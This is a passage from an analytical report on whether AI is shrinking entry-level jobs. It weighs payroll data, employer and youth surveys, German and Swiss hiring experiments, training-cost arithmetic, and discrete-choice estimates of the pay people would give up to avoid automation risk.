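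That widening is weaker evidence for AI's effect than it seems. Most people who were aged 22 to 25 in November 2022 are now over 25. If employers had cut entry-level hiring once in 2022 and kept it at the lower level, the number of employees aged 22 to 25 would have kept falling for nearly four years as the larger groups hired earlier passed 25. A lasting shift to remote work could therefore produce a widening gap even if AI had no effect.

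The case that AI has not made entry-level jobs scarcer also has a weakness, because much of its evidence comes from a time when AI could do less. Frank and colleagues' unemployment records end in October 2025 and Lambert and Schindler's data end the same year, so neither covers 2026, when AI systems became able to complete much longer tasks.

AI has probably contributed to the shortage of entry-level jobs, particularly where people hand whole tasks over to it, but no study has established how much. Payroll records from the next few years should help narrow the possible explanations. By 2027, nearly everyone aged 22 to 25 will have turned 22 after ChatGPT's release, so a one-time cut in hiring in 2022 could no longer explain a gap that keeps growing.

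## How do hiring managers see young applicants and their fears?

Most hiring managers expect AI to change entry-level jobs in their own organisations rather than eliminate them, at least over the next few years. Young people tend to be more pessimistic, but pollsters have rarely asked both groups the same question.

In November 2025 the Harris Poll surveyed 1,002 US hiring managers and about as many job seekers for Express Employment Professionals, a staffing company. The company's report, *AI Is Driving Workplace Gains but Deepening Job Anxiety for US Workers* (2026), says that 73% of the job seekers were scared that companies would not need to hire as much because of AI, and 64% of the managers said AI could allow their company to reduce its headcount. The 73% measures fear rather than expectation, and managers who think AI could allow cuts may not plan any, so the two figures don't show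 that the groups agree. The job seekers were also adults of all ages, so the 73% doesn't measure young people's fear specifically.

Managers' actual plans were milder. Among managers whose companies planned to cut headcount or hold it steady for part of 2026, 17% cited AI as a reason, up from 9% in spring 2025.

### The "AI and Early Careers" surveys

A British study found a clearer gap between young people's fears and employers' expectations, although it covered very few employers. *AI and Early Careers* (2026) is a joint report by Prospects, a graduate careers service, and the Institute of Student Employers (ISE), whose members recruit students and school leavers. In November and December 2025, Prospects surveyed 710 users of its website, half of them at university and about a third at school or college. AI had led 13% to change their career plans and another third to consider it. ISE collected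 answers from 30 of its members, and none expected AI to cause large-scale job losses within three years, according to Prospects' *AI early career fears rise* (2026).

That result is weaker than it sounds. If one employer in 20 expected large losses, a random sample of 30 would miss all of them about a fifth of the time. ISE's members also aren't a random sample, since an employer that has stopped recruiting beginners has little reason to belong.

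Many of the 30 expected some losses. *AI early career fears rise, but employers focus on evolution* (Tyler, 2026) reports that 17% planned to reduce entry-level hiring over the next three years, while 27% expected growth and 53% expected no change. They blamed the market, restructuring and tight budgets more than AI. But among those who predicted what share of entry-level roles AI would replace, half said 1% to 10%, 18% said 11% to 25%, and 32% said none. Nearly a quarter of the 30 made no prediction.

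A larger ISE survey of 144 employers in January and February 2026 had similar results. ISE's *Entry-level work reshaped not replaced* (2026) reports that 40% expected AI to replace no entry-level roles within three years, 42% expected it to replace up to a tenth of them, and 18% expected more.

### Are young people too pessimistic?

*Most employers have no plans to replace graduate roles with AI* (Times Higher Education, 2026) quotes the joint report's conclusion that students and graduates "often overestimate the scale and immediacy of automation risk". The two surveys can't establish this, because employers were looking three years ahead, while a 20-year-old is choosing work for decades. A student could accept every employer's forecast and still avoid an occupation because it may shrink in ten years.

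Employers may also be wrong about the next three years, in either direction. *AI career anxiety is rising faster than job losses* (Rea, 2026) reports that more than half of the employers surveyed said AI was changing roles more slowly than they had expected. That supports the view that people overestimate the speed of change, but these employers answered last winter, and AI has become considerably more capable since.

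Young people and employers agreed that translation was vulnerable to AI. Respondents who had planned to become translators or interpreters overwhelmingly moved to other sectors, and employers listed translation among the tasks AI was most likely to automate. Respondents who had planned careers in technology or business more often stayed in their field and aimed for work involving AI.

Among the roughly 92 respondents (13% of 710) who had changed their plans, 69% cited the risk of replacement and 36% said that AI skills they had learned had influenced them, so fear wasn't the only reason. These percentages are rough because the group is small. The changes are also self-reported, and respondents may have counted a new idea as a changed plan, as well as a new degree.

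American executives seem more hopeful than the British employers. Strada, an education non-profit, surveyed nearly 1,500 executives and senior talent leaders for *Entry-Level Hiring in the AI Era*. Of these, 46% expected AI to have a positive effect on entry-level hiring in 2026 and 17% expected a negative one, according to the Kentucky Chamber's *New Report Examines How AI Is Reshaping Entry-Level Hiring* (2026).

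The employers in Randstad's survey, by contrast, were gloomier than workers. This may be because Strada asked executives about their own organisations, while Randstad asked about entry-level roles in general. Managers, like workers, may expect more trouble elsewhere than in their own workplace. Executives also have a reason to describe their own use of AI as good for jobs.

### Panels and leading questions

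Nobody has a list of all hiring managers, so pollsters can't draw a random sample from one. Commercial pollsters usually use online panels, whose members volunteer and often earn small rewards, and ask screening questions to find those who hire people. Some members may falsely claim to hire in order to qualify. Even if everyone is honest, the owner of a five-person shop may count as much as the head of recruitment at a bank. Surveying 1,000 people instead of 200 reduces random error but doesn't solve either problem.

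The wording of survey questions can also influence the answers. In Express Employment Professionals' *Rising Skill Demands Squeeze Entry Level Hiring, Shrinking Talent Pipelines* (2026), 60% of hiring managers said that giving entry-level tasks to AI was more efficient than recruiting and training someone to do them. This comparison includes the cost of training but not what a trained employee contributes later. In the same survey, 79% called entry-level jobs essential or very important for developing future talent. A manager can hold both views, so a headline based on only one of these figures would be misleading.

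In the survey, 80% of managers also thought AI could be vital for closing what Express Employment Professionals calls "the widening skills gap seen in new hires". If Harris used those words in its question, managers had to accept that the gap was widening before they could answer. Other commercial pollsters have asked managers whether AI is more reliable than Generation Z, which invites them to judge millions of people as a group and by the standards of software.

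Express, which places workers with employers, also has a commercial interest in the subject, as General Assembly does.

### Are young applicants unprepared?

Employers rate young recruits much lower than young people rate themselves. In General Assembly's *Entry-level workers still seen as unprepared* (2025), 22% of company leaders in the United States and Britain said entry-level employees were very or completely prepared for their jobs, up from 12% in 2024. Among Generation Z workers, 58% thought entry-level employees were well prepared. The Chartered Management Institute, a British professional body for managers, found a wider gap when it polled more than 1,000 managers and 514 people aged 18 to 24, according to Stan's *Only 6% of UK managers think Gen Z is work-ready* (2026). The Washington Times (2026) describes a similar contrast in a survey by Gallup and the Lumina Foundation, a higher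 education non-profit.

| Source | Employers | Young people |
|---|---|---|
| Stan | 6% say Generation Z recruits have the skills to succeed | 45% say they started work with those skills |
| General Assembly | 22% say entry-level employees are very or completely prepared | 58% say entry-level employees are well prepared |
| The Washington Times | 70% say recent graduates need moderate or significant extra training | 88% of students say their degree will be enough to start a job |

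Other employers view new graduates more favorably. *Employers Say New Grads Are Largely Prepared for Work* (Gatta, 2026) reports that employers surveyed by NACE, an American association of colleges and employers, considered them reasonably well prepared. The executives Strada surveyed rated graduates they had hired between 3.5 and 4.0 out of 5 on each of eight skills.

Much of the disagreement depends on which answers pollsters count as satisfied. Another 47% of the leaders General Assembly polled called entry-level employees "somewhat prepared", and counting them as satisfied would raise the total from 22% to 69%. The British leaders were also more positive than the American ones, with 42% choosing one of the top two answers compared with 18%. The 6% in the Chartered Management Institute's poll is therefore a poor guide to British employers in general.

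General Assembly found that 56% of leaders blamed entry-level workers' shortcomings on a lack of soft skills, such as communication, while 13% blamed a lack of technical skills. Young people who fear that AI will devalue their technical training may therefore be worrying about something other than what interviewers judge them on.

Some evidence supports one reply to these complaints, that employers have stopped teaching beginners how to behave at work. *5 top trends from ISE's Development Survey 2026* (Tyler, 2026) reports that the typical budget for developing new recruits was £180,000, 10% less than the year before. In General Assembly's survey, 78% of leaders held employees responsible for having the right skills, while 61% held employers responsible. Stan adds that 82% of the British managers had received no training when they were promoted, so they may be poorly prepared to coach anyone.

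But a smaller budget can also mean fewer recruits to train, and some kinds of training have expanded. Over half of the employers in ISE's survey had increased induction time on professional conduct and the move from education to work. In General Assembly's survey, the share of leaders who said their company trained new employees adequately rose from 67% to 80%. Leaders may overrate their own companies, but 71% of workers agreed that the training was adequate.

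The other reply is that every generation hears the same complaint. When millennials started work, older people criticised them in similar terms, and opinions still depend heavily on the respondent's age. In General Assembly's survey, 12% of baby boomers thought entry-level employees were well prepared, compared with 26% of Generation X and 45% of millennials.

Some evidence supports the familiar complaint about young workers. The share of employers in ISE's surveys reporting more performance problems with school and college leavers rose from 12% in 2022 to 29% in 2026. This is better evidence of a real change than most of the polls, because the employers were describing their own recruits rather than a generation and ISE has tracked the answer over several years. The pandemic is a plausible cause. Steve Pemberton of the consultancy Seramount told Fortune that people who began their careers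 remotely missed the chance to learn by watching colleagues (Lin, 2026, *Employers ranked AI tool skills last of 8 in a Gallup survey*).

Some young recruits probably need more help with working life than their predecessors did, but the polls don't show that most are unfit to hire.

### Does it help to show AI skills?

Gallup and Lumina asked 2,500 US hiring decision-makers in August 2026 what they valued in entry-level recruits, and 83% rated communication skills "very important". Only 30% said the same of using AI tools effectively, the lowest of the eight skills listed. Strada's executives also put AI literacy last. Yet 68% of employers in the Gallup survey said AI had affected the skills they look for. Pemberton's explanation is that AI can draft a message to a customer in seconds, but somebody still has to notice that it promises an unconfirmed delivery date.

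AI skills can still determine which of two similar applicants gets an interview. In *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects*, Stephany, Teutloff and Leone (2026) ran a discrete-choice experiment with 1,725 people who had hiring experience, mostly in Britain and the United States. Each participant saw 10 to 15 pairs of invented CVs for an office assistant, graphic designer or software engineer and chose whom to invite for an interview. The researchers randomly varied whether a candidate had AI skills and whether a certificate supported those skills.

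Mentioning AI skills raised a candidate's chance of an interview invitation by about 8 to 15 percentage points. Certificates added little beyond a candidate's own claim to have the skills, except for office assistants without a degree, whose chances rose by up to 25 points with a university certificate. AI skills helped graphic designers less, whose recruiters worried more about AI harming creative work. Recruiters who often used AI themselves rewarded AI skills much more than those who rarely did, so an applicant's chances may depend on who reads the CV.

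Participants said which of two imaginary candidates they would choose, whereas a real vacancy may attract hundreds. The younger candidates were about 32 and typically had several years' experience, so the result may not hold for someone with none. Applicants can also easily add "prompt engineering" to a CV, and if most of them do, it will no longer set anyone apart.

Recruiters struggle to tell real skill from a polished application. In *Four Years of GenAI* (2026), 58% of hiring professionals said they often or always asked candidates about their experience with generative AI, but only 27% were confident that their methods identified genuine skill. Some described candidates who interviewed well and then could not do the work. Two-thirds of employers surveyed by ISE worried that graduates might use AI to misrepresent their abilities during selection, up from about half in 2025.

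Young workers seem to have noticed this suspicion. Lin (2026), in *Only 18% of Gen Z workers want to build AI skills*, describes a Seramount survey in which workers aged 29 and under were far less eager than older colleagues to develop AI skills, and links their reluctance to fear of an AI stigma. An applicant may therefore benefit from listing AI skills but still be hurt if an interviewer suspects that AI wrote their answers. Employers can avoid some of this guesswork by watching people work. Drexel LeBow's *Early Career Skills Outlook* (2026), based on 647 US employers, describes internships and similar placements as the main setting where employers evaluate candidates.

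### Do managers notice the fear?

There is little evidence on whether managers notice young applicants' fear of AI, and less on how they respond. In the Express survey, which offers the most direct figure, 70% of hiring managers believed employees were worried that generative AI would make them "useless". However, the managers were describing employees in general, not young applicants, and the question itself mentioned the worry, so their agreement doesn't show that they had seen it in anyone.

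Over half of ISE's employers had seen more anxiety among new recruits. A third had seen more uncertainty about careers, and a third had seen more financial pressure. ISE's results don't separate worry about AI from worry about money. They also cover only people who were hired, so they leave out applicants who were turned down and people whose fear kept them from applying.

None of these surveys measured whether applicants who admit to fearing AI are less likely to get the job, but anxiety could count against them indirectly. Sarah Gershman, who runs a communication training company, told Fortune that young professionals often become so nervous about impressing an audience that they give far too much information. An interviewer might conclude that such an applicant is poor at communication, the skill employers say they value most, without learning what the applicant was anxious about.

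Employers have mainly responded with general wellbeing support. In ISE's survey, 31% had increased the induction time they spend on mental health and wellbeing, and 76% offered new recruits mental health support, though only 64% considered it effective. Workers in Prospects' survey wanted more specific help, including training in AI, openness about how their employer uses it, and reassurance about job security. Many employers may be unable to provide the training. According to Express Employment Professionals' *Job Seekers Fear AI Will Replace Them*, most hiring managers said their company lacked the resources or training to help employees use AI. Reassurance is also difficult because nearly a quarter of the employers in the joint study would not predict how many entry-level roles AI would replace.

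## Do employers hire and train fewer beginners because of what they expect from AI?

Some employers say they have already cut jobs because of what they expect AI to do later. *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential—Not Its Performance* (Davenport and Srinivasan, 2026) describes a December 2025 survey of about 1,000 executives. According to Tom's Hardware, more than 600 of them said they had made layoffs in anticipation of AI. That figure covers layoffs in general, so it doesn't show how many fewer beginners employers hired. But beginners are the easiest people to cut early, because an employer who hires one pays now for work that will mostly come later.

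### A cost repaid over five years but not over two

Suppose a beginner costs an employer $20,000 more in the first year than their work is worth, counting wages and the time colleagues spend teaching them. After that, the trained worker brings in $6,000 a year more than they cost. Five such years bring in $30,000, which leaves the employer $10,000 ahead. If the employer expects AI to take over the work after only two of those years, the return is $12,000 and the employer loses $8,000. An employer who expects this won't hire the beginner, even if AI can't yet do any of the work and the forecast turns out to be wrong.

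An employer may decide against hiring a beginner even without being certain that the skill will lose its value early. If *p* is the chance that the skill will pay off for only two years instead of five, the expected profit in dollars is 10,000 − 18,000*p*, which becomes a loss once *p* exceeds about 56%. If a quarter of trained workers would quit after two years anyway, hiring loses money once *p* exceeds about 41%.

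An experienced recruit who needs little training would still be worth hiring for two years. The same forecast can therefore lead employers to hire fewer beginners but just as many experienced workers, which resembles the pattern in US payroll records.

### Telling German employers what machines can do

To test whether expectations affect hiring, researchers have to change them. Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025) did this in *Beliefs about Bots* with an information experiment, in which researchers give randomly chosen people a fact and compare their later beliefs and plans with those of people who didn't receive it. Between November 2024 and April 2025, they emailed the tax advisers on Germany's official register, at more than 80,000 addresses, and got usable answers from 1,736 firms. Few responded, but those who did broadly resembled the profession in age, sex and region. Most ran small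 businesses, and the median firm had nine employees.

Each employer first estimated what share of the core tasks in four occupations machines could already do. One randomly chosen group of employers then saw only their own estimates. The other three groups also saw estimates from the research institute of Germany's Federal Employment Agency, for either the two less skilled occupations, the two more skilled ones or all four. The institute's figures were 100% for tax clerks, 80% for certified tax assistants, 62% for tax advisers and 57% for auditors.

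Nearly all the employers had given lower estimates. This was almost inevitable for tax clerks, since no estimate could exceed 100%, but 98% of employers also guessed too low for tax advisers, the occupation most of them practised. Among employers who saw all four figures, the average estimate rose by 13 percentage points for tax clerks and by 9 for tax advisers. The table shows how a change in beliefs of that size affected employers' plans and forecasts.

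| Plan or forecast | Average without the information | Effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring over three years, as a share of staff | 13.6% | No clear effect |
| Dismissals over three years, as a share of staff | 23.1% | No clear effect |
| Revenue growth | 12.2% | +1.6 |
| Profit growth | 10.4% | +2.6 |
| Wage growth | 6.3% | +0.3 |
| Firm plans further training for staff | 76% | +5 |
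| Firm plans to adopt AI | 71% | +9.4 |

The employers seem to have concluded that automation would make their staff more productive, not unnecessary. The information raised their expected growth in revenue per hour by 7.3 points for tax clerks and 3.6 points for tax advisers. German law fixes many of the fees, so most of this extra revenue would have to come from serving more clients. Expected wage growth barely changed, so staff would receive very little of the extra revenue.

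The training result is weaker evidence about beginners than it seems, because it concerns further training for people the firm already employs. The clearest increase was in specialised courses and certificates. A firm can send its current clerks on an AI course and still take on fewer trainees.

Brüll and colleagues also checked the firms' stated hiring plans against their job advertisements. Between April and August 2025, the information made no detectable difference to the share of firms that advertised a vacancy. But only 1.3% of firms without the information advertised one, and the margin of error ran from a fall of 0.19 percentage points to a rise of 0.50. The result is therefore compatible with anything from about 15% fewer firms advertising to about 38% more.

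Tax firms also had unusual reasons to keep hiring. In 2023 Germany had more than 3.5 vacancies for every unemployed tax clerk, and the law reserves some filings for licensed advisers. Several employers said clients want to deal with a person, and some clients still hand over a year's receipts in a box. The same information might have had a larger effect in an occupation with plenty of applicants and no such legal protection.

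In response to the information, firms that already used AI regularly planned less hiring and fewer dismissals, though the differences from other firms were small. Fewer dismissals are good for people who already have a job, but together with less hiring they leave fewer openings for newcomers.

### Giving Swiss employers a date

The German employers learned what machines could do in 2024, but not when their own firms would start using them. An employer who plans to use the software to serve more clients has no reason to expect a trained clerk to benefit the firm for only two years instead of five. Swiss researchers also gave employers a date.

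Gschwendt and Schilter (2026), in *Automation in the Wake of GenAI*, presented hypothetical scenarios to recruiters at more than 2,800 Swiss firms, covering over 100 occupations. Gschwendt, Schilter and Wolter (2024) had set out the design beforehand in *The Effect of Automation on Firm-Based Training*. Each recruiter was to imagine that an internal analysis had concluded that nothing would change for two, four or six years, and that technology would then take over 20%, 40% or 60% of a trained specialist's tasks. A computer randomly picked three of the nine combinations for each firm, and the recruiter said how each would affect the number of apprentices the firm would take on that year.

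Firms planned larger cuts when more tasks were due to disappear and when the change was due sooner. Both results fit the training example. Swiss apprenticeships last three or four years, so automation in two years would arrive before the apprentice had qualified. If it arrived in six years, the employer would first get two or three years of skilled work. Planned cuts were also larger in routine occupations and in those more exposed to AI.

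The average cuts appear to have been modest, given how drastic the scenarios were. Stefan Wolter, who helped design the experiment, charted early results in a 2024 talk, *Bedeutende Entwicklungen in der Berufsbildung und Ausblick* ("Important developments in vocational training and outlook"). The chart's scale ends at 16%, which suggests that firms planned to cut at most about one apprenticeship in six, on average, even when 60% of a specialist's tasks were due to disappear. The final estimates may differ somewhat.

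Large firms planned bigger cuts than small ones. One possible reason is that a firm with a single apprentice can't cut by 10%. Another is that some firms profit during the apprenticeship, because apprentices do useful work for low pay, while others lose money at first and train in order to hire skilled staff later. Small firms more often lose money at first, and the researchers had predicted that firms that profit during training would react more strongly. Such a firm doesn't need five more years to recover its costs, but it loses its reason to train apprentices once technology takes over their tasks.

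A firm may cut apprenticeships because it expects to need fewer specialists. It may also expect to need just as many but no longer want to train them itself, which Gschwendt and Schilter call "erosion of the training pipeline". On average, this erosion accounted for less than a third of the planned cuts. Most of the cuts came from employers who expected to need fewer specialists, so they would not in themselves leave those employers short of staff. Erosion made up a substantially larger share when technology was due to take over a high proportion of tasks, and in routine and AI-exposed occupations.

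The recruiters were making hypothetical choices, so they lost nothing by answering carelessly. The scenarios also made automation certain, whereas real employers have to choose between conflicting forecasts. The experiment shows that a firm date for automation would make employers train fewer beginners, but not how many employers have such a date in mind.

### What employers say about their own hiring

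Among US employers that have at least explored using AI, more say it has increased their entry-level hiring than reduced it. In a survey of executives by the Strada Institute for the Future of Work, 46% of these employers said AI had increased it in 2025 and 13% said AI had reduced it, the Kentucky Chamber reports. When employers in the survey named the main factor holding back hiring in 2026, 33% chose economic conditions and 16% chose greater use of AI.

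Recruiters at large international companies gave a bleaker picture. The Graduate Management Admission Council (GMAC) surveys recruiters for business schools, and its *Corporate Recruiters Survey 2026 Report* (2026) covers 621 recruiters and hiring managers in 39 countries, more than half of them at Global Fortune 500 companies. A third of the employers were replacing at least some entry-level jobs with AI. The share was 40% in technology, 36% in manufacturing and 17% in products and services. Recruiters most often mentioned coding, data entry and customer service.

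Both surveys can be right, because Strada asked about the overall effect on hiring, while GMAC counted any employer that had replaced some entry-level jobs, however few. A bank that replaced five data-entry clerks with AI and hired 20 more junior analysts would be both replacing entry-level jobs and increasing entry-level hiring. Some of GMAC's recruiters may also have been describing plans, since the report's text says that employers "have replaced" entry-level jobs, but its chart gives the share who say they "will replace" them.

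Strada's sample probably makes prospects for beginners look better than they are. According to Strada Education Foundation's *Entry-Level Hiring and AI* (2026), a recorded discussion of the results, the survey covered organisations that hire at entry level, defined as jobs needing three years' relevant experience or less. It would therefore have missed employers that had stopped hiring beginners altogether. In the same discussion, Joseph Fuller of Harvard Business School called the findings "early-innings" results. He pointed out that large companies had so far concentrated their use of AI in a few functions, such as marketing and IT, which is little guide to what will happen as it spreads.

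Employers' forecasts of their own hiring also tend to be too high. In GMAC's 2025 survey, 80% of employers expected to hire graduates with a master's degree in data analytics that year, but 70% of those surveyed in 2026 said they had done so. For finance degrees, the figures were 74% and 68% (Fore, 2026, *Gen Z's hiring hell is real*). Forecasts for people with bachelor's degrees have been more accurate. The samples change from year to year, so part of each gap may exist because different employers answered.

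Surveys of chief executives differ even more widely. In 2026, 9% of chief executives of large US companies told the consulting firm KPMG they planned to cut their workforce that year because of AI, while 55% expected AI to increase their hiring, according to Axios' *More CEOs envision hiring than firing due to AI, CEO survey finds* (2026). But in a survey by the consulting firm Mercer, 99% of chief executives expected AI and automation to reduce headcount at least somewhat within two years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Executives are cutting jobs for an AI future that hasn't fully arrived*. An executive who expects to cut ten jobs in one department and add a hundred in another could belong to both the 55% and the 99%. None of these figures is specific to beginners.

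### A forecast or an excuse?

Managers who blame AI for job cuts may sincerely expect it to do the work. They may also prefer that explanation to admitting that sales are falling or that they hired too many people. Tom's Hardware describes accusations that companies have exaggerated AI's abilities to draw attention away from poor results.

There is some evidence that AI isn't the real reason for many cuts. The research firm Gartner surveyed 350 executives at companies with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, and 80% of the companies had reduced their workforce. Many had done so regardless of how far they had adopted AI, and the cuts were not associated with higher returns on investment, according to Angelo (2026). If AI were already doing the work of the people who left, the companies that cut staff should have had higher returns.

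Employers that cut back on entry-level hiring had often not yet seen gains from AI. In a Gartner survey of 110 heads of human resources in late 2025, 22% said that at least one business leader in their organisation had stopped hiring for entry-level roles because of AI automation. A single leader may run only a small team, so the 22% doesn't mean that whole companies had stopped hiring beginners. Gartner (2026) reports that only one organisation in five had obtained significant value from AI. According to Fortune (2026), finance chiefs in a separate survey reported productivity gains that the researcher John Graham considered more a wish than a fact.

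Surveys like these can't separate an honest forecast from an excuse, because either way the manager cuts jobs before AI can do the work and gives AI as the reason. The German experiment avoids this problem because Brüll and colleagues chose at random which firms received the information, so those firms had no more reason to look for an excuse than the others.

The reason employers are hiring fewer beginners affects how long the shortage of openings may last. If managers are blaming AI for hiring cuts caused by weak sales, hiring should recover when sales do. If they are cutting back because they expect AI to do the work, hiring could recover if AI falls short. If AI has already taken over the work, the openings may not come back.

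### Who trains the next experts?

In February 2026, IBM announced that it would triple its entry-level hiring in the United States that year, including for software developers. Nickle LaMoreaux, its head of human resources, said that "AI can do most of" the entry-level jobs of two or three years earlier, according to Axios' *IBM plans to triple entry-level hiring this year because of AI* (2026). IBM has therefore rewritten the jobs. Its junior developers now spend less time coding and more time with clients, and new human resources staff step in when chatbots fail, according to Business Report's *IBM bets on young talent as AI reshapes the workforce*.

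IBM's example shows that an employer can expect AI to do most entry-level tasks and still want more beginners, but one example is not enough to conclude that many employers will do the same. Tripling entry-level hiring may add few jobs if the original intake was small, and IBM may hire fewer people than it planned. IBM also sells AI to other companies, so it benefits from the message that companies can use AI and still need young workers.

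LaMoreaux predicted that the companies hiring more beginners now will be the most successful in three to five years, according to Fortune (2026). The argument is that companies that stop hiring juniors will later run short of mid-level staff. Even if that is true, other companies have a reason not to copy IBM, since each can hope to hire people whom another company has trained.

In the earlier example, an employer spends $20,000 training a beginner who then brings in $6,000 a year more than they cost. A competitor could offer that worker a raise of $3,000 a year and still gain $3,000 a year without paying for training. If the first employer matches the offer, it recovers only $15,000 over five years and loses $5,000. Each company does better by letting others train beginners, but if they all do this, there will be nobody with the right experience to hire.

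This problem is much older than AI, but uncertainty about AI makes it worse. A company that doesn't know whether it will need specialists in five years can save the cost of training them now and hope to recruit from a competitor if it does need them. This is sensible for one company, but every company that waits reduces the number of specialists available later.

A shortage of experienced workers would partly correct itself, because their wages would rise and make training worthwhile again. But that would take years, since a company that notices the shortage in 2030 and starts training beginners won't have workers with five years' experience until 2035. Beginners could also pay for part of their training by accepting lower wages, as apprentices do, but US payroll records show little sign that they are doing so.

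Even companies that keep hiring beginners may teach them less. In Strada's survey, about a third of employers said AI had reduced the foundational or skill-building tasks that entry-level workers do. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) uses a mathematical model to show why this could matter for the whole economy. In the model, beginners learn by working alongside experts, who pass on practical knowledge that is hard to write down. Contracts can't fully cover this teaching, because nobody can verify how much the expert has taught.

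In Ide's model, better automation of entry-level work raises output as soon as firms adopt it. But if it moves beginners away from the most productive experts, it can slow later growth and leave people worse off overall, even when the number of beginners in work stays the same. Technology that lets more beginners learn from the best experts has the opposite effect. The model shows that these effects could happen but doesn't estimate how often they do. If they do happen, stable entry-level employment would not be enough to prove that beginners are being trained well.

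### Can AI make beginners worth hiring sooner?

AI may also reduce the cost of training. Brüll and colleagues cite a study in which customer service agents became 14% more productive with generative AI, and the least experienced gained the most. If AI cut the first-year loss in the example from $20,000 to $10,000, the employer would be $2,000 ahead after two years. Even an employer who expected the skill to become worthless after that would have a reason to hire.

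Fore reports that the chief executives of IBM, Amazon's cloud business AWS and the self-driving truck company Waabi remain keen to hire young recruits, and that some leaders consider early-career workers more comfortable with new AI tools than their older colleagues. Fuller advises companies to pair a veteran who knows the business with a recent graduate who knows the technology. The graduate could then be useful from the start and still learn from an expert.

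But a tool that helps beginners catch up can also reduce the value of experience. In the 2024 talk, Wolter warned that people with little training, using technology, could replace workers with mid-level skills, while the owners of the technology kept most of the extra value. Employers would then have more reason to hire beginners but less reason to train them further. Young people might find a first job more easily but not get the pay rises that used to follow.

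AI helps beginners in this way only while someone still has to work with it. If AI can do the same work alone for less, a beginner's higher productivity is no reason to hire them. The customer service agents in the study used AI to answer customers better, but the recruiters in GMAC's survey named customer service among the work that AI was replacing.

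## How much pay would people give up to avoid an occupation that may be automated?

Swiss teenagers wanted about 12% more pay to accept an occupation with a 20-point higher risk of replacement by technology within five years. Swiss adults, choosing for an imaginary child, valued safety much more: they would give up about 17% of the median salary to reduce the risk over ten years by 10 points. Both results come from discrete-choice experiments, in which people choose between hypothetical options that differ in a few features. Researchers use these choices to estimate how much pay people would trade for each of the other features, an amount economists call willingness to pay.

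Real occupations come with a fixed combination of features, but in such experiments researchers can vary the features one at a time. This lets them separate motives that are mixed together in records of real choices. For example, Swiss teenagers searched less for apprenticeships exposed to AI after ChatGPT's release, but Gschwendt and colleagues point out that the teenagers may have feared replacement, preferred work that doesn't involve AI, or felt they would need more training to use it.

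### From a choice card to a price

Cattaneo, Gschwendt and Wolter (2024), in *How Scary Is the Risk of Automation?*, surveyed 5,952 Swiss residents aged 25 to 60 in autumn 2023. Each person saw seven pairs of careers and picked one from each pair. The careers differed in annual pay, highest qualification, seniority and automation risk over the next ten years. The researchers told respondents to assume that working hours and job satisfaction were the same in both careers. This is one of the pairs:

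| | Career A | Career B |
|---|---|---|
| Highest qualification | Degree from a university of applied sciences | Apprenticeship certificate |
| Position | No management role | No management role |
| Annual pay | CHF 100,000 | CHF 130,000 |
| Automation risk | 30% | 45% |

Someone who chooses career B accepts 15 points more risk for an extra 30,000 Swiss francs (CHF) a year, while someone who chooses career A would probably want more money to take that risk. One answer gives only a rough limit on what a person would accept, but the researchers could estimate the average extra pay people would want for more risk from thousands of answers to pairs with different gaps in pay and risk. The features could be combined into more than 2,500 choices, so the researchers used software to select 21 pairs that would give precise estimates, and showed each person seven of them.

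To calculate the price, Cattaneo and colleagues used a random-utility model. It assumes that people choose the career with the higher utility, meaning the one they value more overall, and that utility has two parts:

*U* = *V* + *ε*

*V* depends on the features on the card, while *ε* covers everything else that affects the choice, such as a careless click. Each feature changes *V* according to its weight, *b*:

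*V* = *b*(pay) × pay − *b*(risk) × risk + the weighted values of qualification and seniority

Under a standard assumption about how *ε* varies, the probability that someone chooses career B is

P(B) = exp(*V*(B)) / [exp(*V*(A)) + exp(*V*(B))]

This is the logit formula. It gives 50% when the two careers are equally attractive and approaches 100% as B's advantage grows. A computer then finds the weights that best fit people's choices.

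In the simplest version of the model, an extra CHF 10,000 of pay raised *V* by 0.325, while an extra 10 points of risk lowered it by 0.532. In the pair above, career B therefore gains 3 × 0.325 = 0.975 for its higher pay and loses 1.5 × 0.532 = 0.798 for its higher risk. The difference in qualification hardly matters, so B is ahead by 0.177, and the formula predicts that about 54% of people would choose it.

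The price of safety is the pay rise that exactly cancels the extra risk. For 10 points of risk, it is

willingness to pay = (0.532 / 0.325) × CHF 10,000 ≈ CHF 16,400 a year

This version assumes that everyone weighs pay against risk in the same way. Cattaneo and colleagues also estimated a "mixed logit" model, which lets the weights differ from person to person, and got an average price of CHF 15,333, or about 17% of Switzerland's median salary of CHF 88,000. The simple model's price is about 19% of that salary. The summary of the 2024 draft gives the higher figure as "almost 20 percent".

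*Swiss workers are worried about the risk of automation* (2025), a post on the economics blog Sex, Drugs and Economics, reports that people would give up 17% of their pay to avoid an occupation that may be automated. The post takes this figure from a 2025 article in the *Journal of Economic Behavior & Organization*.

### Whose career were the adults choosing?

Cattaneo and colleagues asked Swiss adults to imagine that they had a 40-year-old son or daughter, and to choose a career for that child. The 17% is therefore the pay cut they would accept for the child rather than for themselves.

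This design let the researchers offer everyone the same choices, whatever the respondent's own age or job. A 40-year-old is close to the peak of a career but too young to escape automation by retiring early. The researchers also expected respondents to care about a child's welfare and choose accordingly.

These reasons also make a high price more likely. The respondent loses nothing when the child earns less, and people may be more cautious for their children than for themselves. A 40-year-old also has about two decades of experience to lose and less time than a beginner to recover the cost of retraining. The result is therefore weak evidence of what a 20-year-old would give up when choosing a first occupation.

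Whether respondents actually had children made no clear difference. On average, parents were willing to give up CHF 434 less than other people, a difference within the margin of error. People aged 50 and over were willing to give up about CHF 2,100 more than people under 35. Sex, Drugs and Economics suggests that older people may have been thinking of their own children, but the age gap remained after the researchers accounted for parenthood.

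Other differences between groups were also small. Women would have given up about CHF 690 more than men, and people who described themselves as risk-seeking would have given up about CHF 990 less than others. Individuals varied far more, from a few who seemed to prefer the riskier career to some who would have given up about CHF 50,000 a year.

Respondents also gave up more pay to reduce the risk of automation when that risk was higher. In a presentation of the results, Cattaneo and colleagues reported that respondents valued a 10-point reduction at CHF 11,474 when the risk was between 30% and 45%, and at CHF 18,421 when it was between 45% and 60%. Respondents gave up about CHF 2,400 more to protect a career that required a university degree than one that required an apprenticeship, possibly because a degree takes longer to earn and they would lose more if the occupation disappeared.

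### What Swiss teenagers wanted in return

Between February and April 2025, Gschwendt and colleagues asked teenagers about their own future by adding choice cards to an official Swiss survey of young people leaving compulsory school. Of those invited, 68% answered the survey. The analysis covers 7,285 adolescents aged about 15. Most were still at school, and some had just started an apprenticeship.

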